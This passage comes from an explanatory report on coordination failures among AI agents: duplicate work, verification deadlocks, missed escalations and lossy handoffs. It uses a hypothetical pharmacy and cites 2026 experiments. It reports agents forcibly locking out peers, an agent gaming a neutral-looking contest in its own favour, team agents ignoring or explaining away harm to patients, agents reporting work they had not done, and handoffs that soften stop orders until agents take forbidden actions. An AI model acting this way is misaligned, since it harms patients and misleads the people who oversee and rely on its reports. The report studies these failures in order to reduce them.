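Similar agents can also duplicate work without any distrust. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work) with the same name. If the pharmacy ran two copies of the order agent, both might pick the same urgent order at once for the same reason.

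### Mistaking instructions for sabotage

In Anthropic's migration experiment, described earlier, reversals turned into open conflict when three agents with incompatible instructions took each other for saboteurs. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents agreed to a truce or were still in conflict after four hours.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each left dozens of runs unresolved, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, but in some runs of both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed this.

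Whether these agents acted in good faith depends on the stage of the conflict. At the start, they shared no task, so "good faith" hardly applies, but none of them meant any harm. Suspecting sabotage then was therefore the same error as residual distrust.

Once an agent deliberately disables or deceives another, it is no longer acting in good faith, and its peers have reason to be suspicious. An auditor shouldn't count their caution after that point as residual distrust. The auditor should therefore find the first such act in the log and judge the caution before and after it separately.

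A truce doesn't prove good faith either. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in, which is what a pharmacy would want. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to decide which language performed best. In one of these runs, an agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The losers then gave up the work their instructions required.

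### Counting duplicates, reversals and conflicts

An auditor can measure these failures with three rates.

The *duplicate rate* is the share of actions that repeat something already done, counting only actions that are unsafe to repeat. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) uses a similar measure for software tasks, the share of completed tasks that another agent had already completed.

The *reversal rate* is the share of a peer's changes that an agent undoes without new information. Mediratta and colleagues count an overwrite when an agent removes at least half the lines that the previous agent just added, and a redo when at least three removed lines come back on the next turn. In their data, the first agent's feature worked in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one. The overwrite and redo counts compare text, so a line counts as lost even if the next agent only reworded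 it.

The *conflict rate* is the share of jointly edited records in which an agent overwrites a change it hasn't seen. Measuring it requires logging which version of the record the agent had read.

In one invented month, the pharmacy's auditor finds:

| Measure | Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doses | 20 | 4,000 dose orders | 0.5% |
| Reversals of the record agent's changes | 18 | 300 changes | 6% |
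| Conflicting writes | 25 | 2,500 orders edited by both agents | 1% |

The auditor then looks at what the acting agent knew. In 12 of the 20 repeated doses, the record agent had already reported the dose as given. Distrust could explain only those 12, because in the other eight the order agent had no report to doubt. In six of the 18 reversals, a new blood result justified the change, which leaves 12 reversals, a corrected rate of 4%. The conflicting writes are the weakest evidence of distrust because, by definition, the agent hadn't seen the change it overwrote.

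The auditor should count safe and unsafe repeats separately, because a low duplicate rate can still be serious. Twenty double doses in a month could injure several patients, whereas marking the same prescription as checked 500 times would harm nobody.

### Receipts for completed work

Khatua and colleagues recommend turning promises into something a partner can check, such as a pasted copy of the changed code or an exact agreement on where each agent will insert its work. In a deployment, the most useful form is a *receipt*, a record of an action written by the system that carried it out rather than by the agent that reports it.

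In the pharmacy, the charting system could create a receipt whenever a nurse records a dose. The order agent could look up a dose number and see whether and when the ward gave that dose, but nothing else from the patient's record, so the hospital could keep its privacy rule.

A receipt reduces duplicates by making reports easier to check. If a pharmacist's check costs 90 and catches 90% of errors, and acting on a false "dose given" report causes a loss of 2,000, the order agent should check only when more than 5% of these reports are wrong. If looking up a receipt costs 1 and catches 95% of errors, the threshold falls to about 0.05%. The order agent can then check almost every report without waste, and even a very distrustful agent does little harm. The ordering system could also refuse any order for a dose that already has a receipt, which would protect patients whatever the agents believe.

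Sarkar simulated this with 32 simple scripted workers sharing a pool of tasks. With no coordination, 78% of completed tasks were duplicates. When workers had to reserve a task before starting, the figure was still 64%, because a reservation doesn't stop anyone from redoing a task that is already finished. Adding a shared record of finished tasks reduced it to zero. The workers always obeyed the record, so this result shows what such a record can achieve when agents rely on it. Sarkar also built the tool under test and hasn't yet tested it with language models.

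To prevent reversals, a receipt should name the request behind a change as well as what changed and who changed it. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, the edit history showed who had changed what, and reversals increased. "Dose cut to 250 mg by the record agent" could look like a mistake, but "dose cut to 250 mg at the doctor's request after today's kidney test" gives the order agent a reason to leave the dose alone. Whether this would reduce reversals is untested.

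To prevent conflicting writes, a receipt needs a version number. With each change, an agent states which version of the order it read, and the system rejects the change if someone has edited the order since. *Claim Plane* (2026), a design for coding agents that work in parallel, goes further by having agents declare what they intend to change and giving them a temporary exclusive right to write. Each new right carries a higher number than the last, so the system can refuse a late change from an agent whose right has expired.

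The time limit is important because agents often fail to complete closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock or handing a task to the next agent. In Lai and colleagues' tests, even the strongest models failed more than 58% of these actions. Without a time limit, a prescription reservation that the order agent never released would block the patient's treatment.

Software should enforce these rules where it can. Du and colleagues gave new agents working rules that earlier agents had developed. Many of these rules required evidence before anyone merged a change. The new agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of test cases with no inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

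A receipt is only as reliable as the system that writes it. A charting entry shows that a nurse recorded a dose, but not that the patient swallowed it or that the dose was right. Receipts can also go out of date. Lai and colleagues give the example of an agent that relies on old stored data to report that a software release succeeded, while live monitors show it failing. The order agent should therefore look up the receipt when it acts, rather than rely on a copy that the record agent pasted into a message an hour earlier.

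## Agents that wait for each other's proof

A check can also do harm by never finishing. Suppose the order agent won't place an antibiotic order until the record agent has cleared it. The record agent doubts that the request comes from a real prescription, so it won't open the patient's record until it sees a signed order number from the hospital's ordering system. But the system issues that number only when the order agent places the order. The waits form a closed chain:

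order agent → needs clearance from → record agent → needs a signed order number from → order agent

In a *verification deadlock*, each agent waits for proof that only another waiting agent can supply. Each demand for proof looks reasonable on its own, but no agent will ever get the proof it is waiting for.

An auditor should distinguish agents that are waiting for each other's proof from agents that keep exchanging confirmations ("Confirmed." "Thank you, please confirm receipt.") that no longer affect the decision. In one test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents told to relay each other's messages kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. This is a weak example of endless confirmation because a user stepped in every few messages and made them write more.

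Slow convergence differs from deadlock because more time would resolve it. Each round brings the agents new information or reduces their disagreement. A deadlock ends only when an agent acts without the proof or gets it from somewhere else.

### Deadlock without distrust

Agents can deadlock without doubting anyone. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic puzzle in which five diners sit around a table with one fork between each neighbouring pair, and each diner needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat.

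When the agents moved simultaneously and couldn't talk, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. A run counted as deadlocked as soon as every fork was taken and nobody could eat, even though an agent could still put its forks down. Claude Opus 4.5 also failed in 60% of runs when the agents took turns. Most of these failures happened because the agents chose to wait so often that the run reached its time limit, not because of cycles.

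For Gemini, a single round of messages before each move hardly helped (87% deadlock), but three rounds eliminated deadlock in all 20 runs, as did a paragraph in the prompt telling every second agent to start with the fork on its right. The pharmacy could likewise set the sequence in which its agents supply proof. The record agent would clear the drug on the prescription number alone, the order agent would place the order, and the record agent would then match the signed number before the drug leaves the pharmacy.

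### Why certainty never arrives

Even agents that trust each other completely will stall if each demands certainty before it acts. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains this with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, he loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

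General A sends "attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so he won't attack yet. General B realises this and sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B can't tell that it did, and he knows A won't attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and the problem starts again.

No number of messages can guarantee that the generals attack together if any message might be lost. Suppose some plan did work, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together or not at all, the other general has to attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest. A plan with no messages can't work either, because B would never hear of the attack.

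The generals need *common knowledge*, which means that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one level. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) conclude in *Common knowledge revisited* that if the generals follow fixed rules that never let one attack alone, and neither attacks when no messages get through, neither ever attacks.

Good faith doesn't help the generals coordinate. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* describes them as one team with identical interests, whose only opponent is the environment that controls the messages.

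The pharmacy faces the same problem when a patient switches from one blood thinner to another. The record agent has to stop the old drug, and the order agent has to order the new one. If only one of them acts, the patient gets both drugs or neither. If each waits until it is certain that the other will act, the switch never happens.

Fagin and colleagues describe two weaker standards that agents can meet:

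- The agents act within a set time of each other. This works if every message arrives within a known time. The record agent stops the old drug and sends a notice, and the order agent orders the new drug when the notice arrives.
- If one agent acts, the other eventually does too. This works if every message arrives sooner or later, however long it takes.

If messages can disappear for good, the agents can't guarantee even the first standard and have to accept a small risk. Suppose the network loses one message in a hundred at random. If the record agent sends its notice three times, the chance of losing all three is one in a million, and the order agent doesn't have to acknowledge any of them. This assumes the losses are independent, but a network outage could block all three. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the real chance of loss is often hard to estimate.

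Some designs for agent systems accept that agents may stall. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a classical result that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision when messages can take arbitrarily long and one participant may fail. It requires agents to agree before they commit any action, but leaves open how they should stop waiting. In engineering terms, this rule preserves safety (nothing invalid happens) but not *liveness* (the group eventually decides). In a hospital, a patient can still die while such a system waits, much as indecision caused most of the deaths in the escape-room game.

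### What a warning does to agreement

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether a warning about hostile peers makes a harmless group stall. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number to all the others with a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. Agreement was valid only if every honest agent held the same number and that number was a starting number.

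The agents ran Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models, in groups of 4, 8 or 16, and none was hostile. When the prompt said that the network might contain malicious agents, Qwen3-14B groups reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs. Without that warning, they did so in 75.4% of runs and took half as long. Most failures were timeouts rather than agreement on an invalid number.

The published wording of the second prompt states that there are no malicious agents and that all agents are honest, and it adds "trust them!" Berdoz and colleagues, however, describe this prompt as leaving out any mention of malicious agents. The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and the effect of deleting the warning alone could be smaller than 16 points.

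The number of runs is also unclear. The text gives 600, but two models, three group sizes and two prompts make 12 configurations, and 25 runs of each make 300. That would be 75 runs per prompt for Qwen3-14B, or 150 if the total was 600. Neither fits the percentages, since no whole number of successes out of 75 or 150 gives 59.1%. Some runs may have dropped out. With 75 runs per prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 31 points, and with 150 from about 6 to 27. (The number of runs that a repeat would need is under "Showing that distrust caused the failure".)

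Distrust is a plausible explanation for the difference. Agents in this game had no way to prove that a peer was honest, so a warned agent that held out for better evidence would wait until time ran out. But the warning also made the question harder, because warned agents had to judge whether the honest agents agreed without knowing which ones were honest. The outcome rates don't show whether distrust or the harder question mattered more.

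Distrust also can't explain most of the failures. Qwen3-14B groups failed in about 25% of runs even when the prompt told them to trust each other, so the warning accounts for at most 16 of the 41 failures per hundred runs that included it. Qwen3-8B reached valid agreement in only 15.8% of runs across both prompts, which looks more like a lack of ability. Larger groups also did worse, with 33.3% valid agreement among 16 agents and 46.6% among four.

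Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to groups of eight honest ones. Even one made valid agreement collapse, again mostly through timeouts. They don't compare the two prompts in these groups, so the results show the warning's harm when no agent is hostile but not its benefit when some are.

The experiment used small models from one family and an artificial task, agreeing on an arbitrary number. Agents in a pharmacy can argue from evidence, which could make agreement easier, but they also have more to disagree about. The experiment is a reason to test a warning before using it, but the 16-point difference is not an estimate for any real deployment.

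### Agreement rules outside the agents

If a warning in the prompt makes agents stall, the developer can move the protection into the software around them. Anand and Pappas tried this in June 2026 with a similar number game (*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*). They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and added hostile agents that tried to pull the group towards opposite ends of the range.

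Classical theory guarantees that a method for reaching agreement exists if fewer than a third of the agents are hostile. The agents often failed to agree even well below that limit. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that sorts the proposals and removes the lowest and highest few before an agent sees them, for example two from each end if there may be two hostile agents. With the filter, the groups agreed in nearly every run.

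The filter also seemed to help when no agents were hostile. When it removed six proposals from each end, the agents agreed in all ten runs, compared with six of ten without it. Ten runs are too few to be sure, especially since unfiltered groups agreed in 70 to 90% of runs in the other tests without hostile agents. A filter could plausibly help honest agents agree by removing outlying proposals.

This game was easier than the earlier one, because the agents didn't have to vote to stop and could settle on any number. The hostile agents also proposed extreme values, which the filter removes. In a network where each agent heard from only some of the others, the agents usually agreed even without the filter, so it added little.

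The method is of little use to the pharmacy. It discards the highest and lowest values, which works for numbers such as proposed doses but not for a yes-or-no fact such as whether a patient is allergic. Discarding one value from each end also requires at least three values, and the pharmacy has only two agents.

### Proof in small pieces

Two agents can still avoid a deadlock if each sends evidence that the other can check in part. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested this with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed financial trades and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. They focused on trades that followed the rules but came close to the limits.

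When the trader sent only the proposed trade, the risk manager approved between 0% and 9% of these borderline cases. When the trader also filled in four fields, such as the trade's purpose and whether the risk was within the limit, the risk manager approved more than 96%. The risk manager audited some proposals at random. Checking one randomly chosen field per audit worked about as well as checking all four. Unacceptable trades made up 0.6% of approvals when it checked one field and 1.0% when it checked all four.

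Much of the rise in approvals comes from the experiment's design. The experimenters told the risk manager to reject borderline proposals that lacked the fields, so the result doesn't show how a model would behave without that instruction. They also didn't compare the fields with an explanation in ordinary prose.

The evidence that random audits deter false claims is weaker still. Approvals were just as high without audits, and the one-field audits never caught anything. The trader may simply have made few false claims. The audits also checked fields against the true answer, which a pharmacist often lacks.

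The format can still help break a deadlock. The order agent could send the prescription number, the prescriber, the ward and the time with each request. All four details exist before anyone places an order, so the record agent would no longer have to wait for a number that doesn't exist until the order is placed. It would clear the request at once and check one field in a random sample of cases.

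### Finding wait cycles in the logs

Agents in a deadlock usually can't tell that they are in one. Halpern and Moses use deadlock as an example of a fact that a group at first knows only jointly, meaning that no single agent knows it, but someone who combined everything the agents know would. The auditor therefore has to combine the agents' logs to find the deadlock.

Each time an agent postpones an action, the software should record when the wait began, what the agent needs, who can supply it, the deadline, and when the wait ended. The auditor can then draw an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for. If following the arrows leads back to an agent already on the path, there is a cycle. A cycle can also include people, for instance if the order agent waits for the record agent, the record agent waits for the pharmacist, and the pharmacist waits for the order agent's draft.

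If an agent could get what it needs from somebody else, a cycle isn't yet a deadlock, and the auditor has to check that the alternatives are stuck as well. If the arrows end at someone who is merely busy, there is no cycle. (Repeated queries to a peer that doesn't respond are covered under "Missed escalations and failed handoffs".)

Suppose the pharmacy handles 2,000 urgent orders in three months, each with a deadline of 60 minutes, and 90 of them miss it:

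| What held up the order | Orders |
|---|---|
| Wait cycle | 36 |
| Repeated confirmations with nothing new | 14 |
| Agents still narrowing a disagreement | 10 |
| Busy pharmacist or missing stock | 30 |

For each of the 36 cycles, the auditor applies the threshold from "How much checking is right" to every proof that an agent demanded. In 24 cycles, at least one demand went beyond calibrated checking. Removing any one wait breaks a cycle, so residual distrust could explain all 24. In the other 12, every demand was justified, and the fault lies in the order of the steps.

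The auditor should also measure the share of all orders decided within 15, 30 and 60 minutes. An average decision time would leave out orders stuck in a deadlock, because they have no decision time, so the pharmacy could look faster as its deadlocks got worse.

### Limits on checks and default actions

To stop agents from waiting forever, the pharmacy needs a limit on checks and a default action when agents reach it. The threshold formula suggests how long to wait. A check prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so an agent should stop waiting once the delay has caused that much loss. If each minute of delay to an urgent antibiotic causes a loss of 10 and the record agent is wrong 0.2% of the time, the check prevents an average loss of 18 and the limit is just under two minutes. At an error rate of 5%, the check prevents an average loss of 450 and the limit is 45 minutes.

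An agent that follows this rule doesn't need to know when the answer will come. At worst, it waits up to the limit and then acts unchecked, and its total loss is about twice what it would have been if it had acted unchecked from the start.

Agents may not keep to such a limit on their own. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job contract within four to six minutes of simulated talking time. Pairs running GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in only 4% of negotiations when they knew just the total time, and in 32% when every message also showed the time left. When the limit was a number of messages instead, 98 to 100% reached a deal. The timed pairs exchanged about seven messages, and five were enough under the message limit, so lack of room to negotiate doesn't explain their failures.

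The negotiators had partly opposed interests and could not check a clock, so agents on a shared task might do better. Still, the result is a reason to give an agent a limit it can count, such as "one request to the pharmacist, then the default", and to have software track the time.

The right default depends on the order:

| Situation when the limit is reached | Default |
|---|---|
| Restocking saline, supplier's price unconfirmed | Place the order |
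| Changing a long-term medicine, reason unconfirmed | Keep the current prescription |
| Starting an antibiotic, penicillin allergy unconfirmed | Order a suitable drug unrelated to penicillin |

A default must not depend on anything a waiting agent has to supply, or it will become part of the cycle. The log should also mark the action as a default, so no agent later reads the order as proof that somebody checked the allergy.

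A default of "go ahead" keeps orders moving, but it is safe only when an error would do little harm. This default let through the child's overdose in the earlier example. It also lets an attacker get round the check just by delaying the answer. An auditor should therefore review how often each default runs as well as how often it causes harm.

### When no default is safe

Sometimes both acting and waiting are dangerous. Suppose a patient has a bloodstream infection, the allergy list hasn't loaded, and the only effective drug in stock is a penicillin. If there is a 10% chance that the patient is allergic, giving the drug unchecked has an expected loss of 1,000. If a pharmacist can settle the question in 15 minutes, the loss from waiting is 150, so waiting is clearly better. If nobody can settle it for three hours, the loss from waiting is 1,800, so waiting is worse. The right choice depends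 on how soon an answer will come, and agents in a deadlock don't know that.

The agents should then escalate the decision to a human with the authority to make it. They should do this as soon as they see that no default is safe, rather than at the deadline, because the pharmacist needs time to read the case. The request should state which fact is missing, the two options and the latest safe time to decide. Meanwhile, the order agent can have the penicillin prepared but not released and ask other hospitals for an alternative, since the pharmacy can reverse both steps.

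A pharmacist can break the cycle by opening the old records or phoning the ward, since neither requires proof from an agent. But if the pharmacy's procedures require the record agent's clearance before the pharmacist may release the drug, the pharmacist has to wait too.

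## Missed escalations and failed handoffs

An *escalation* passes a problem to a human or a supervising agent with the authority to decide. A pharmacist, for example, can settle a case that the agents can't, but only if the case reaches the pharmacist. Distrust between agents can prevent an escalation even when one of them has correctly recognised the danger.

Suppose three patients on one ward develop a fever within hours of an infusion. The record agent sees the fevers, the order agent sees that all three bags came from the same batch, and only the pharmacist can withdraw a batch. To limit the messages the pharmacist gets, the hospital has the record agent send warnings of this kind through the order agent. The warning can then go missing in three ways:

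- The order agent discounts it. The record agent raised a false alarm about a batch last month, so the order agent files the message and carries on.
- The record agent never sends it. Its notes show that its last five warnings got no answer, so it writes down the fevers and does nothing more.
- Each agent looks for proof on its own. The record agent waits for blood cultures, and the order agent asks the supplier about the batch. Unlike in a deadlock, both waits will end, but patients keep getting the infusion in the meantime.

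Waiting for proof is rarely worth it when a call to the pharmacist does so little harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the batch is contaminated, a contaminated infusion does an average harm of 10,000, and the ward starts two infusions an hour. Each hour of waiting then has an expected harm of 2,000, compared with 90 for a needless call. The agents should call at once and look for proof while the pharmacist decides.

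To find where warnings stop, an auditor can list the dangers that at least one agent wrote down and follow each one through the logs. In an invented year, the pharmacy's auditor finds 50:

| What happened to the warning | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Reached the pharmacist in time | 34 |
| Stayed in the record agent's notes | 5 |
| Reached the order agent but went no further | 6 |
| Reached the pharmacist too late, after the agents had looked for proof | 3 |
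| Reached the pharmacist in time, but the pharmacist didn't open it | 2 |

Distrust could explain at most 14 of the 16 failures, those in the three middle rows. It may explain fewer, because the record agent may have thought the fevers were unrelated, and the order agent may have lost track of the message. The list also leaves out dangers that neither agent noticed.

### Requiring a second agent to agree

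A pharmacy can build distrust into its procedures by requiring both agents to agree before either alerts the pharmacist. Suppose the record agent checks each dose against the patient's weight and kidney function and detects 90% of dangerous doses. The order agent checks each dose against the usual doses of that drug and confirms 80% of the dangerous ones, and the two agents' errors are independent.

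The pharmacist hears of 72% of the dangers (0.9 × 0.8) if both agents have to agree, but 98% if either can escalate, because then the pharmacist misses only the 2% that both agents miss (0.1 × 0.2).

Acting on a flag from either agent, instead of requiring both, causes more false alarms. If each agent wrongly flags 5% of safe orders and their errors are independent, both flag the same safe order 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and at least one flags it 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

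Which rule is better depends on the loss from a missed danger. The table assumes 1,000 orders, 10 of them dangerous, with a loss of 10,000 for each miss and 90 for each false alarm.

| Rule | Dangers missed | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 2.8 | 2.5 | 28,200 |
| Record agent decides alone | 1.0 | 49.5 | 14,500 |
| Either can escalate | 0.2 | 96.5 | 10,700 |

Letting either agent escalate is best here, as long as the loss per miss is more than about 5,300. Between 2,350 and 5,300, it is better to let the record agent decide alone, and below 2,350, to require both to agree. These thresholds rise when dangerous orders are rarer. If only one order in 1,000 is dangerous, requiring agreement has the lowest total loss even at 10,000 per miss, because for each dangerous order there are many more safe ones that can trigger false alarms.

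The rule also determines how much harm distrust can do. Suppose the order agent starts to doubt the record agent and confirms only 50% of real dangers instead of 80%. If both have to agree, the share that reaches the pharmacist falls from 72% to 45%. If either can escalate, it falls only from 98% to 95%.

All these figures assume that the agents err independently, which is optimistic if they run the same model or read the same wrong weight. The share of dangers that both agents catch and the share that at least one catches always add up to 170%, the sum of their separate catch rates. So when their errors overlap more, the first share rises by as much as the second falls. The same is true of false alarms, where the two shares add up to 10%.

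| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught if both must agree | 72% | 78% | 80% |
| Dangers caught if either can escalate | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| False alarms if both must agree | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |
| False alarms if either can escalate | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5% |

In the last column, requiring agreement misses ten more dangers in every hundred and prevents no false alarms. The order agent's opinion is useless in that case, so the record agent should escalate alone.

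An agent that sees its peer's verdict first may also go along with it instead of working out the answer independently. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes this tendency, based on 22,500 test interactions with three models. The order agent should therefore record its own judgment of a dose before it sees the record agent's.

### When the pharmacist stops reading

Agents that escalate everything cause the opposite failure. If either agent can escalate alone, the pharmacist gets about 106 alarms per 1,000 orders, and only 9% of them are real. Requiring both agents to agree reduces this to about 10 alarms, of which 74% are real. A pharmacist who finds that nine alarms in ten are false may start to skim them.

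Assuming the pharmacist would act on every real alarm under the stricter rule, the more open rule catches more dangers only if the pharmacist still acts on more than about 73% of its real alarms (0.72 / 0.98). *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes the general point that one person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but not hundreds. It recommends explicit criteria that balance the burden of interrupting a human against the risk of letting the agent act alone.

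A compromise is to let either agent escalate and use the second opinion only to rank the alarms. The pharmacist would first see the 10 alarms that both agents raised. About 3.7% of the alarms that only the record agent raised are real, so reading one prevents an average loss of roughly 370. These alarms are still worth reading at a cost of 90 each, but they can wait a few minutes.

The content of the message matters too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that an escalation name the outcome at stake, ask a question answerable in one line, list the options with a recommendation, and explain why the system can't decide. Its test of the format is whether engineers learn to ignore the messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the exact wording of the original goal, what the agent has already tried, and enough saved state to resume the work.

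For the contaminated batch, the order agent could write: "Three patients had fevers after infusions from batch 4471. I recommend withdrawing it now, and only you can authorise that. Another batch is in stock. Do you approve the withdrawal?" The agent should also stop supplying the batch while it waits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if an agent keeps acting while an escalation is pending, the human's refusal may come after the harm.

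### What the experiments on escalation tested

Models differ greatly in how readily they escalate, even when no other agent is involved. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. The model was usually also told how accurate a simple prediction rule was for similar cases.

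If the human never makes a mistake, the best policy is the checking threshold from earlier. With the pharmacy's figures, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − 90 / 10,000, or 99.1%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two other models escalated so readily that their estimates were above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted the result. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it had more room to reason and its prompt described an error as four times as bad as an escalation.

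An order agent may rarely escalate simply because the model it runs on rarely escalates. The auditor can compare how often the agent escalates its own concerns with how often it passes on equally serious ones from the record agent. Only a lower rate for the record agent's concerns would suggest distrust.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents, all running the same model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

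Programs built by teams often caught fewer cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often. When they saw that it missed patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or say that someone else should fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. When they controlled for whether the agents had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the average gap disappeared. They caution that this doesn't prove these behaviours caused the gap, because they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them.

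Requiring coding agents to escalate every safety concern to the manager didn't reliably help. This may be partly because agents can only escalate harms they notice, and on average, at least one agent noticed harm to patients in just 27% of ordinary team runs. Making one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the increase to 32 points. On a second task, recommending news articles, the safety lead alone made almost no difference, but combining it with the specification still helped.

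None of this evidence isolates the effect of distrust. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's models had no peer agents, and the model that labelled Srinivasan and colleagues' transcripts had no label for doubting a peer. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether an agent fails to escalate a peer's concern because it distrusts that peer. The three routes described at the start of this section are plausible, but nobody has measured how often they occur.

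### Handing over unfinished work

A *handoff* transfers unfinished work, and the responsibility for it, from one agent to another. Suppose the pharmacy runs one copy of the record agent at night and another by day. At 07:00 the night copy hands over 40 prescriptions that it hasn't finished checking. One is for vancomycin, an antibiotic whose safe dose depends on the patient's weight and kidney function. The note on that prescription reads "dose checked".

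If the day copy distrusts the note, it rechecks all 40 prescriptions, which takes four hours at six minutes each and delays the urgent ones. If it accepts the note, it relies on a check it can't assess, because the night copy didn't record what it looked at.

The night copy used last week's kidney test because the new result wasn't ready, and it may have had doubts about doing so. If its notes showed that the day copy redoes any work with a stated doubt, it may have left the doubt out so that the rest of its work wouldn't be redone. The day copy's caution would then have made the record less reliable, which would justify more caution. This is conjecture, and the night copy may have left out any doubts just because it was writing a short summary.

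Research on software gives a rough idea of what is lost when an agent ignores a record. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had another agent take over. Some successors got only the unfinished code, while others also got the full log, a summary, or structured notes.

Having any of these records, rather than only the code, cut the median number of steps by 20 to 59%. An agent that completely ignores its predecessor's record is in much the same position as one that never had it, so total distrust would waste roughly this saving. The successors also had instructions to verify the record before relying on it, which suggests that a record saves work even for a cautious reader.

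The records had a smaller effect on whether the successor finished the task. The three models tested solved 34 to 46% of tasks with only the code and 49 to 53% with the full log. The shorter notes clearly helped only one of the three models, but the successor's opening prompt was about a ninth as long with them as with the full log.

### How a firm requirement becomes a suggestion

A handoff can also fail when the receiver trusts it completely. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with cases in which a reviewer had correctly found a blocker, such as a missing approval for sharing a document. They had a model rewrite each finding as a handoff in various ways, then gave the handoffs to an agent that couldn't see the original policy.

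When the handoff left the next agent to sort out the approval, it no longer presented the missing approval as a blocker in 76.7% of cases, and the agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. After several rounds of summarising, the handoff no longer presented it as a blocker in 97.2% of cases, but the agent took the forbidden action in only 31.9%. Often the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality. Neither failure occurred when the handoff passed the finding on directly.

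The tasks were synthetic, and Sun and colleagues had told the receiving agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding. The rates of forbidden action are therefore weak evidence about real deployments. The weakening of the message is a more general concern, and it happened without any agent doubting another.

Sun and colleagues also tested a repair on 64 handoffs, most of them weakened. They added four fields stating that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do instead. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The stop field mattered most, since leaving it out raised forbidden actions to 7.0%, while leaving out any one of the other fields did not.

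Telling the receiving agent to check its authorisation was almost as effective, with a forbidden-action rate of 1.6%. But this didn't correct the misleading handoff, so another agent that received it without the same instruction could still make the mistake.

Even small changes in wording can do damage. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that reworded a coding job when delegating it and left out the name of a required data field. The resulting program looked for the data under other names and never read the contract it was supposed to review.

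A useful handoff record for the vancomycin prescription would therefore contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims | The dose suits the patient's weight. |
| Evidence | 62 kg, from the ward chart at 18:00 yesterday, with a link to the entry. |
| Checks already made | The pharmacist confirmed the weight at 22:00. Nobody has checked the dose against a current kidney test. |
| Open questions | The new kidney test is due at 08:00. Last week's result was borderline. |
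| Authority | STOP: do not release the drug before the result. Only the duty pharmacist can lift this. The day copy is responsible for getting the result. |

With this record, the day copy can accept the weight and check only the kidney test. The software should copy names, numbers and stop orders exactly, not let an agent paraphrase them. It should also link each completed check to a receipt from the system that ran it, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done, as the broken promises in shared code showed.

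### Agents that work for different principals

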